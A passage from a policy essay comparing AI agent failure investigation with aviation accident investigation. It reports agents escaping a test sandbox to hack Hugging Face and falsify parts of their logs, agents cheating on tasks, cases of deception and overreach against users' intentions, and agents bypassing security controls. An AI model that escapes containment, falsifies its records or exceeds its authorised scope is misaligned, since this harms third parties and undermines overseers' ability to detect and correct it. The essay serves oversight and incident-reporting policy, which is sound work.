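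Accidents of this kind can be reduced the way jet accidents were, by finding the hazard and dealing with it. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, reaching 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. Once a company separates its test database from the live one, they stay separate, and nobody looks for a way to rejoin them. Defences against attackers tend to stop working sooner. In the same study, defences that matched the text of a forbidden action did less well because rephrased attacks got past them.

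### Which agents are closest to transport

How closely an agent's failures will resemble accidents depends largely on who can give it text to read and what a stranger could gain by misleading it.

| Use of the agent | Who can put text in front of it | What a stranger could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling a company's accounts on a machine with no internet connection | Staff | Little |
| Summarising customers' emails, with no power to send or change anything | Anyone | A misleading summary |
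| Writing code, with web access and outside software packages | Staff, and authors of the pages and packages | Passwords, a way into the company's systems |
| Handling email and payments, or browsing with the user's passwords | Anyone | Money and private data |

The accounts agent is closest to an airliner. Its situations come from the company's own business, so a rate measured on last year's accounts is a fair guide to this year's, provided that the model stays the same. The company has to check that the inputs are its own, because a shared folder can also contain text written by outsiders, such as a supplier's invoice. Anyone can send text to an email summariser. It gives an attacker little to steal, but a misleading summary can still lead a manager to pay a false bill. The agents in the last row are the least like transport systems, and would also save people the most time.

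The shop's invoicing agent falls in between, because customers write the orders. The owner could move it closer to the accounts agent by replacing free-text orders with a form that accepts only product codes, quantities and an address that ordinary code has checked. A fraudster could still submit odd combinations of valid entries, but could no longer send the agent free text. The shop would lose the customers who want to describe what they need in a sentence or two, and handling those descriptions may have been why the shop used an agent.

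## Accident investigation and incident reporting

The fourth premise is that somebody counts and explains serious failures. In aviation, international law requires this, and public bodies do it. The rules for agents cover few failures so far. The public has mostly learned of serious agent failures because a company chose to disclose them, or because a victim or an outside tester noticed.

### How aviation finds a cause

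Annex 13 of ICAO's founding treaty sets out how countries investigate accidents. An accident is an event between the first person boarding for a flight and the last person leaving in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or goes missing. The country where it happens must open an investigation and notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. Each of those countries can send a representative, with the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. For all but the smallest aircraft, countries must also investigate serious incidents, in which an accident very nearly happened.

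An investigation is *independent* if neither the operator nor the manufacturer controls the body that runs it. Annex 13 also requires independence from the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident, as the FAA's did to the 737 MAX crashes. The US investigator is the NTSB, which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1975. It can demand documents and take custody of wreckage, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. Under Annex 13, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law supports this by keeping the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still assign blame using other evidence.

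Much of that evidence comes from two recorders in crash-resistant cases. One keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight data, which on recent US airliners means 88 or more measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. The other keeps the last two hours of cockpit sound on older aircraft and the last 25 hours on new ones. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish the final one within a year. A government that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days but need not follow the recommendation.

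In January 2024, a panel that plugged an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder before it recorded over the event. The NTSB still established that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. The board attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's inspections. A company investigating itself might have found the missing bolts without examining these wider failures.

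A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded with a programme for reporting near misses, and in 1976 it handed the work to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, no crime or accident took place, and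 the person had no violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. They can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report, but they show which approaches and procedures keep confusing crews.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and explains why NASA's role matters. A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies to account for them, but few systems do both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report candidly. Industries that want both usually need more than one system. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Having several channels also means that more events get reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated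 that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, through a main system and at least ten others.

### The weaker version for automated cars

Since June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Driverless-car companies must report other crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. Each company writes its own reports, and NHTSA can respond by asking questions, opening an investigation or seeking a recall.

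No independent body has to investigate a road crash. The NTSB can, but it investigates only a few each year. One was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber for its poor safety culture.

The Cruise case shows what can go wrong when regulators depend on the company's account. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise employees played or tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor connection, and didn't mention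 the pullover or the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

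The full story came out within three weeks because a video existed and two agencies compared what Cruise had told them. If only one agency had been involved, it might have taken much longer.

### What the rules require for agents

Four sets of rules or requests cover serious failures by AI models in the United States and the European Union.

| Rule | What companies report | To whom | Independent investigation |
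|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", within 15 days of discovery | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required, though the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
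| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving their models, immediately | Federal officials | Not part of the demand |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses, if they choose to | The three agencies | Companies analyse the causes themselves |

Three of the four incident categories in California's SB 53 require actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does so, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that narrowed some categories to events that cause harm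 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed.

The law also requires large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries cover risks a company foresees, so they can't replace reports of what went wrong.

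The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report these incidents to national authorities. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry.

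The White House's AI task force demanded disclosures before it had a process for receiving them. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing one. The practices from the standards agency NIST and the two security agencies are more detailed. Hoefer describes their central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

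The new term "control incident" fills a gap in the federal definitions of a security incident. In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that those definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The definitions treat the computer system as the victim, but the AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident. The practices exclude events in which an attacker directed the agent, such as through prompt injection, so a company may have to finish much of its investigation before it knows whether an event qualifies.

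NASA gives pilots an incentive to report incidents, but companies have reasons not to. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

Reporting deadlines also depend on how closely a company watches its agents. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that discovers an incident late still has the full 15 days. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the roughly two-month delay.

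### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced its part on July 21.

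At a hearing on August 10, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Because nobody had been hurt, the hack could only have qualified under the law's category for deception. Sixteen days after the hearing, outside researchers reported that some of the agents had falsified small parts of their own activity logs. That comes closer to qualifying, but someone would still have to conclude that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

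Two reports on the Hugging Face incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's own was 37 pages long and the outside one was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The table compares the terms of the outside investigation with those of an NTSB accident investigation.

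| | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happened | The law requires it | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Time | Usually a year or more | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Scope | The board decides | Seven questions and 18 days of events, agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | The board can compel it | OpenAI supplied it, often on request |
| The system that failed | In the board's custody | The main model was not available to query |
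| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The 18 days ran from June 26 to July 13, but OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

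METR's researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

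The three researchers couldn't read all the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about a hundred working years to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the hack. METR checked what it could by hand. It found that the agents had made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it expects that others remain.

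More time improved the work considerably. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of 1,196. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. The praise has good grounds. Although no law required it to, OpenAI brought in outsiders within weeks, while its own inquiry was still running, showed them unredacted transcripts and asked them back when they found gaps.

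On the forum LessWrong, where the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. METR discloses a conflict of interest because it depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

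An investigator with a legal right of access doesn't have to worry about being invited back. I think the exclusion of the company's own decisions from the scope matters more than the redactions, which METR could at least flag.

A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating those decisions. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to Boone's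 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

This is the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe. Whatever OpenAI gives outside researchers to help the industry learn may also help the people suing it. Aviation's separate safety investigations reduce this problem.

### What counts as a cause

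In July 1989, a disc in the tail engine of United flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and 112 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. Investigators recovered pieces of the disc from farmland and found a fatigue crack that had started at a flaw in the titanium. The flaw had formed when the metal was melted almost 18 years earlier, and the crack had grown a little with each flight. The NTSB concluded that United's inspections should have caught it. Airlines could then remove other discs from the same batch.

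The explanation includes a physical flaw, the process that made it dangerous and the people who could have intervened. A trained model has no known equivalent of the titanium flaw. Its behaviour depends on all its weights together, and nobody can yet identify which ones made it break a rule.

Agent failures have at least three types of cause: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as a prompt injection; and how the agent interpreted its task. For example, a shop's agent might send an invoice to the wrong one of two customers named Patel because its training favoured finishing a job over asking a question, the order book lacked a postcode, and the agent took "the usual address" to mean the last one it used. Changing any of the three might have prevented the mistake.

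Chance complicates the investigation of agent failures, because the same agent can handle the same order twice and make the mistake only once. In the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, agents almost never made the mistake without the hazard, so the hazard clearly caused the failures. Yet most runs with the hazard avoided the mistake. A company can prevent a repeat by removing the hazard, just as an airline can replace a faulty disc, but it still won't know why the model mishandles hazards of that sort.

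To find that out, investigators have to study the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour. The most direct method is an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without part of the data and compares the results. The investigators of flight 232 had no experiment this good, but an ablation is expensive and only the developer can run it.

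In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue against looking for the cause mainly in the model, because an inquiry that ignores the design of the environment and the decisions of managers risks giving the company a defence. Singh (2026) similarly argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the phrase "going rogue" presents the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted.

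Aviation investigators also look for causes within companies. The NTSB traced the Alaska Airlines accident to training and oversight at Boeing, and a similar inquiry into the Hugging Face hack would have examined why the test environment had a way out and why OpenAI took so long to notice. METR did find one organizational cause within its scope. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. A cause in a model's weights is different in kind from a cracked disc, but organizational causes are much the same in both fields.

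### Logs and reruns

Agents have two advantages over aircraft for investigators. A company can record every command an agent issues, everything it reads and usually its written reasoning, which is far more than the 88 measurements and cockpit audio that an aircraft's recorders capture. Investigators can also run the model again if it is still available.

Investigators can't repeat a crashed airliner's flight with one thing changed, but they can rerun an AI agent that way. Anthropic did this with its cybersecurity incidents by editing the evidence in a transcript and checking whether the model still went ahead. Reproducing a frequent mistake can take few reruns. If an agent repeats a mistake 18% of the time, 15 reruns give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.82¹⁵). For a mistake that happens once in a thousand runs, the same chance takes about 3,000 reruns.

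The Hugging Face case shows the limits of both advantages. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There were good reasons to lock away a model that had just hacked another company, but it meant METR could study only what the model had already done. Rerunning a single agent would also have explained only part of the event, because about 1,200 agents had influenced one another over several days.

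The logs were good but incomplete. METR estimates it had a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity for the period. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, all apparently small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the message data on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages much but can't rule it out.

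An airliner can't falsify its own flight recorder, but an agent may be able to write to its own log storage, so the NIST-led practices call for tamper-resistant logs. The evidence may also be scattered. When a shop's agent sends emails, no one company holds the whole record. The agent's supplier has the commands, the model's maker may have the reasoning, and the email company has a record of what was sent. Investigators would also need to know what each tool could do, and all of these records contain customers' private details. Unless a rule sets out who keeps which records and for how long, much of the evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it.

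### Proposals for investigating agents

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the state and EU reporting rules:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have included the Hugging Face hack.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it. Hugging Face could see the intruder but not whose it was.
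- Specify the data that developers must preserve.
- Pilot "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The safe harbour resembles the FAA's protection for pilots, but it would cover a company with lawyers and a commercial interest in how the event looks, rather than an individual who made an honest mistake. It therefore needs tight conditions, and the FAA's exclusions for accidents, crimes and repeat violations are a sensible place to start.

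METR's list covers the access investigators would need. They would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. OpenAI gave METR's researchers nearly complete transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, but not the main model or the training data. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter first inquiries to establish the basic facts, much as aviation investigators issue a preliminary report before the final one.

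Someone would still have to employ the investigators. In 2021 a workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center considered how to adapt the NTSB's model to cybersecurity. In the workshop's report, Rob Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler concluded that inquiries by a company's own staff or contractors can't replace independent ones, that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully unless required to, and that fact-finding should be separate from fault-finding.

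The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under a presidential order. The board could not compel evidence, and some of its members worked for security companies. Even so, its blunt 2024 report found that Microsoft could have prevented a serious breach of its email service by Chinese hackers. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. Congress created the NTSB by statute, so a president would find it much harder to end an NTSB inquiry that way.

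Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports on experts who want a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a looser arrangement in which government, companies and non-profits would all report incidents using a common standard. Singh notes that OpenAI supports a provision in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act that would require independent verification. Verification checks a company's safety claims in advance, so a law requiring it would still need a separate rule for investigating incidents.

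In the meantime, two companies have given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

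Embedded assessors could shorten an inquiry considerably, because they would already know the systems and the staff. They might also hear about near misses that no law requires a company to report. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings, even if Anthropic ignores them.

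## Counting agent failures

An investigation can explain one failure, but estimating how often agents fail also requires counting the failures and measuring how much the agents were used. If only a share c of failures is recorded, the measured rate is c times the true rate, so a rise in the measured rate could mean better reporting or worse agents. For fatal airliner accidents, c is close to 1 because crashes are hard to miss, and airlines know how many flights they made. Most agent failures probably go unrecorded, and there is no agreed measure of agent use to divide them by.

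### What to divide by

Aviation usually counts accidents per flight because most of them happen near takeoff or landing, so a ten-hour flight isn't ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. Waymo counts per mile because a car can crash anywhere along its route. Agents have at least four candidates:

- A *task* is the closest equivalent of a flight, but one task can be a single email and another a week of programming.
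- A *session* is one continuous stretch of work with an agent. Companies can log sessions easily, but a session may hold several tasks or only part of one.
- A *tool call* is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending an email. Calls are also easy to log, but most of them can do little harm.
- An *hour of work* penalises speed. An agent that does the same job with the same mistakes in half the time has twice as many failures per hour.

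Suppose the shop's agent sends 2,000 invoices in a month, each taking five tool calls and 30 seconds, and gets six wrong. It also handles 100 disputes with suppliers, each taking 200 tool calls and half an hour, and gets three wrong.

| Unit | Invoices | Disputes | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 tasks | 3 | 30 | Disputes, by 10 times |
| Per 10,000 tool calls | 6 | 1.5 | Invoices, by 4 times |
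| Per 100 hours | 36 | 6 | Invoices, by 6 times |

An owner deciding whether to give the next dispute to the agent or an employee needs the failure rate per task, because either would handle the whole dispute. The failure rate per call is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which steps go wrong.

If calls fail independently and any failed call spoils the task, the formula for an attacker's repeated tries also converts between the failure rate per call and the failure rate per task. When 0.1% of calls fail, a task of ten calls fails 1% of the time and a task of 200 calls fails 18% of the time. Real agents can recover from a bad call, which lowers the task failure rate, or build on it, which makes the failure worse.

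A log that marks each call as right or wrong doesn't record required calls that the agent never made. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, through 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Accuracy fell steadily as tasks needed more steps in sequence and as agents had more tools to choose from. Among the stronger models, 52% to 57% of failures were missing calls, such as creating a meeting without checking for conflicts.

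The rate of serious harm may need its own denominator, such as the number of irreversible tool calls. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, about 0.8% of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A million calls would therefore include about 8,000 irreversible ones. If two of those went badly wrong, the rate would be one in 500,000 calls or one in 4,000 irreversible calls. Dividing by all calls makes the agent look 125 times safer because the total includes reversible calls, such as reading a file.

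The mix of work behind any denominator also changes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls on the same interface, so an average over all calls describes programming better than it describes payroll. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, reports that the number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic also suspected that users had moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. The failure rate per session could have risen or fallen over those weeks even if the agent had not changed.

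### What the catalogues hold

Three catalogues published in 2026 collect agent failures, and each has its own rule for what gets in.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest count, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged duplicates among 602 candidates to get 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The Registry counts harm as *realized* only if a real party suffered the consequences, so a researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak a customer's emails does not count as realized harm.

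| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker and in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. Neither figure measures how dangerous agents are. Accidents mostly become public because they hurt someone, and researchers try not to hurt anyone when they demonstrate a weakness. The 92 failures also include accidents involving physical machines, such as self-driving vehicles. Subtracting the Registry's figures for generative AI systems from the totals leaves 44 of these, of which 43 caused harm. Of the other 48 accidents, 44 caused harm.

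Across the whole Registry, 38% of records involve realized harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share is 24%. The share depends on who publishes. Leaving out the largest source, a security researcher's website, raises the 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest raises it to 40%. The Registry also gives a campaign with thousands of victims one record, the same as a single deleted database, so the number of records doesn't measure the amount of harm.

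Kumar and colleagues state that the Registry can't give failure rates because it doesn't measure how much people used the agents and because people seldom report when a safeguard worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any safeguard performed. The team also discloses that its employer sells agent-security products, which is a reason to be careful about its choice of records, though refusing to calculate a rate does little to promote those products.

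ROGUE-AI, in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline, has a narrower catalogue. It includes only incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or helped an attacker. Of its 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were researchers' attacks on shipped products, 28 came from companies' own evaluations and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns.

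Checking the 253 incidents first collected against primary sources led to corrections in 76, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A count taken from headlines can therefore include failures that agents didn't cause and miss many that they did.

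METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Twenty-five cases involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

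These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents act this way. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, and chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that asked for anonymity. Anthropic supplied nearly half the list because it had published detailed accounts, so ranking companies by this list would penalise the one that disclosed most. METR's severity grades measure how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so a case can get a high grade even if it harmed no one.

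The counts in the three catalogues can't be added together because the same event can appear in more than one. None of the catalogues measures how much the agents were used. They are good sources of test cases, though. For example, the Registry includes failures that involved no attacker, which security tests made up entirely of attacks don't cover.

### Does more autonomy cause more harm?

Kumar and colleagues labelled each event by how independently the system acted. An *assistant* works within an interaction with a user. An *approval-gated* system needs a person to confirm a consequential step. A *semi-autonomous* agent issues several consequential commands within an assigned task, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database. A *fully autonomous* system runs without a person checking each action, like a bot that picks and publishes its own posts.

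Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share involving realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table gives the count for each group.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
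| Reported vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most of the rise comes from differences in the types of records. Vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve actual harm, make up 92% of the records for assistants and 44% of those for fully autonomous systems. Within a single type of record, the pattern mostly disappears. For example, all four accidents with assistants caused harm, compared with 13 of the 16 accidents with fully autonomous systems.

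A standard correction is to calculate the harm share for each row, then average the rows using the same weights at every level of autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues did this for the whole Registry, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise across the levels. Even these figures are shaky, since the approval-gated group has only one attack in the wild and one accident among its generative systems.

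Autonomy may still cause harm. A person who has to approve a deletion can refuse it, and mistakes people catch this way rarely reach a public catalogue. According to jc-aiwiki, 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study had a human in the loop. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without an approval step and compare the failure rates. The Registry can't replace that test because it contains only events that somebody disclosed.

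### Failures that users don't notice

A catalogue of agent failures can include only those that somebody noticed, and the serious ones may be harder to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) started with 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the complaints into 23 types of failure, such as ignoring an instruction or claiming to have done work that was never done. In July and August 2026, the researchers showed written examples to 73 experienced users. Each user judged five types, saying whether they had experienced the failure and rating its severity and how easy it was to notice on scales from 1 to 5.

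Users tended to rate more severe types of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, 4.24, and 5 of 17 users had experienced it. Exposing private information came next at 4.14, and 1 of 14 had experienced it. By contrast, 15 of 17 had experienced an agent giving in to them against the evidence, a failure that is visible in the conversation.

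Asking people what went wrong is also a poor way to count failures. Before seeing any examples, the users described only 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but after seeing an example, 81% of those asked said they had experienced it. The number of users who had experienced a type had almost no correlation with how often users recalled it or how often Reddit users complained about it.

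If the pattern holds for real failures, a count based on reports will understate severity as well as frequency. Suppose agents make 10,000 failures, of which 100 are severe, and users notice half of the minor ones but only a tenth of the severe ones. The record would contain 4,950 minor failures and ten severe ones. The measured frequency would be about half the true value, and the severe share would appear to be 0.2% instead of 1%.

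The study gives only moderate support for this. Participants gave opinions about written examples, with 14 to 17 people judging each type. Most worked in software or research. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so part of the correlation may reflect fear of the unfamiliar. Someone whose agent had leaked a file without their knowledge would also have answered that this had never happened to them.

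Some severe failures are also obvious. Data loss was the most common harm in the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued, with 32 of 72 cases, while data disclosure accounted for 10. Agents may destroy data more often than they leak it, or deletions may be noticed more often, since an owner soon misses a deleted database but a leak leaves the original in place. The catalogue can't distinguish between these explanations.

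### Fifteen models on the same tasks

A controlled test avoids most of these problems because the researchers choose the tasks and see every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done this way at Princeton on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

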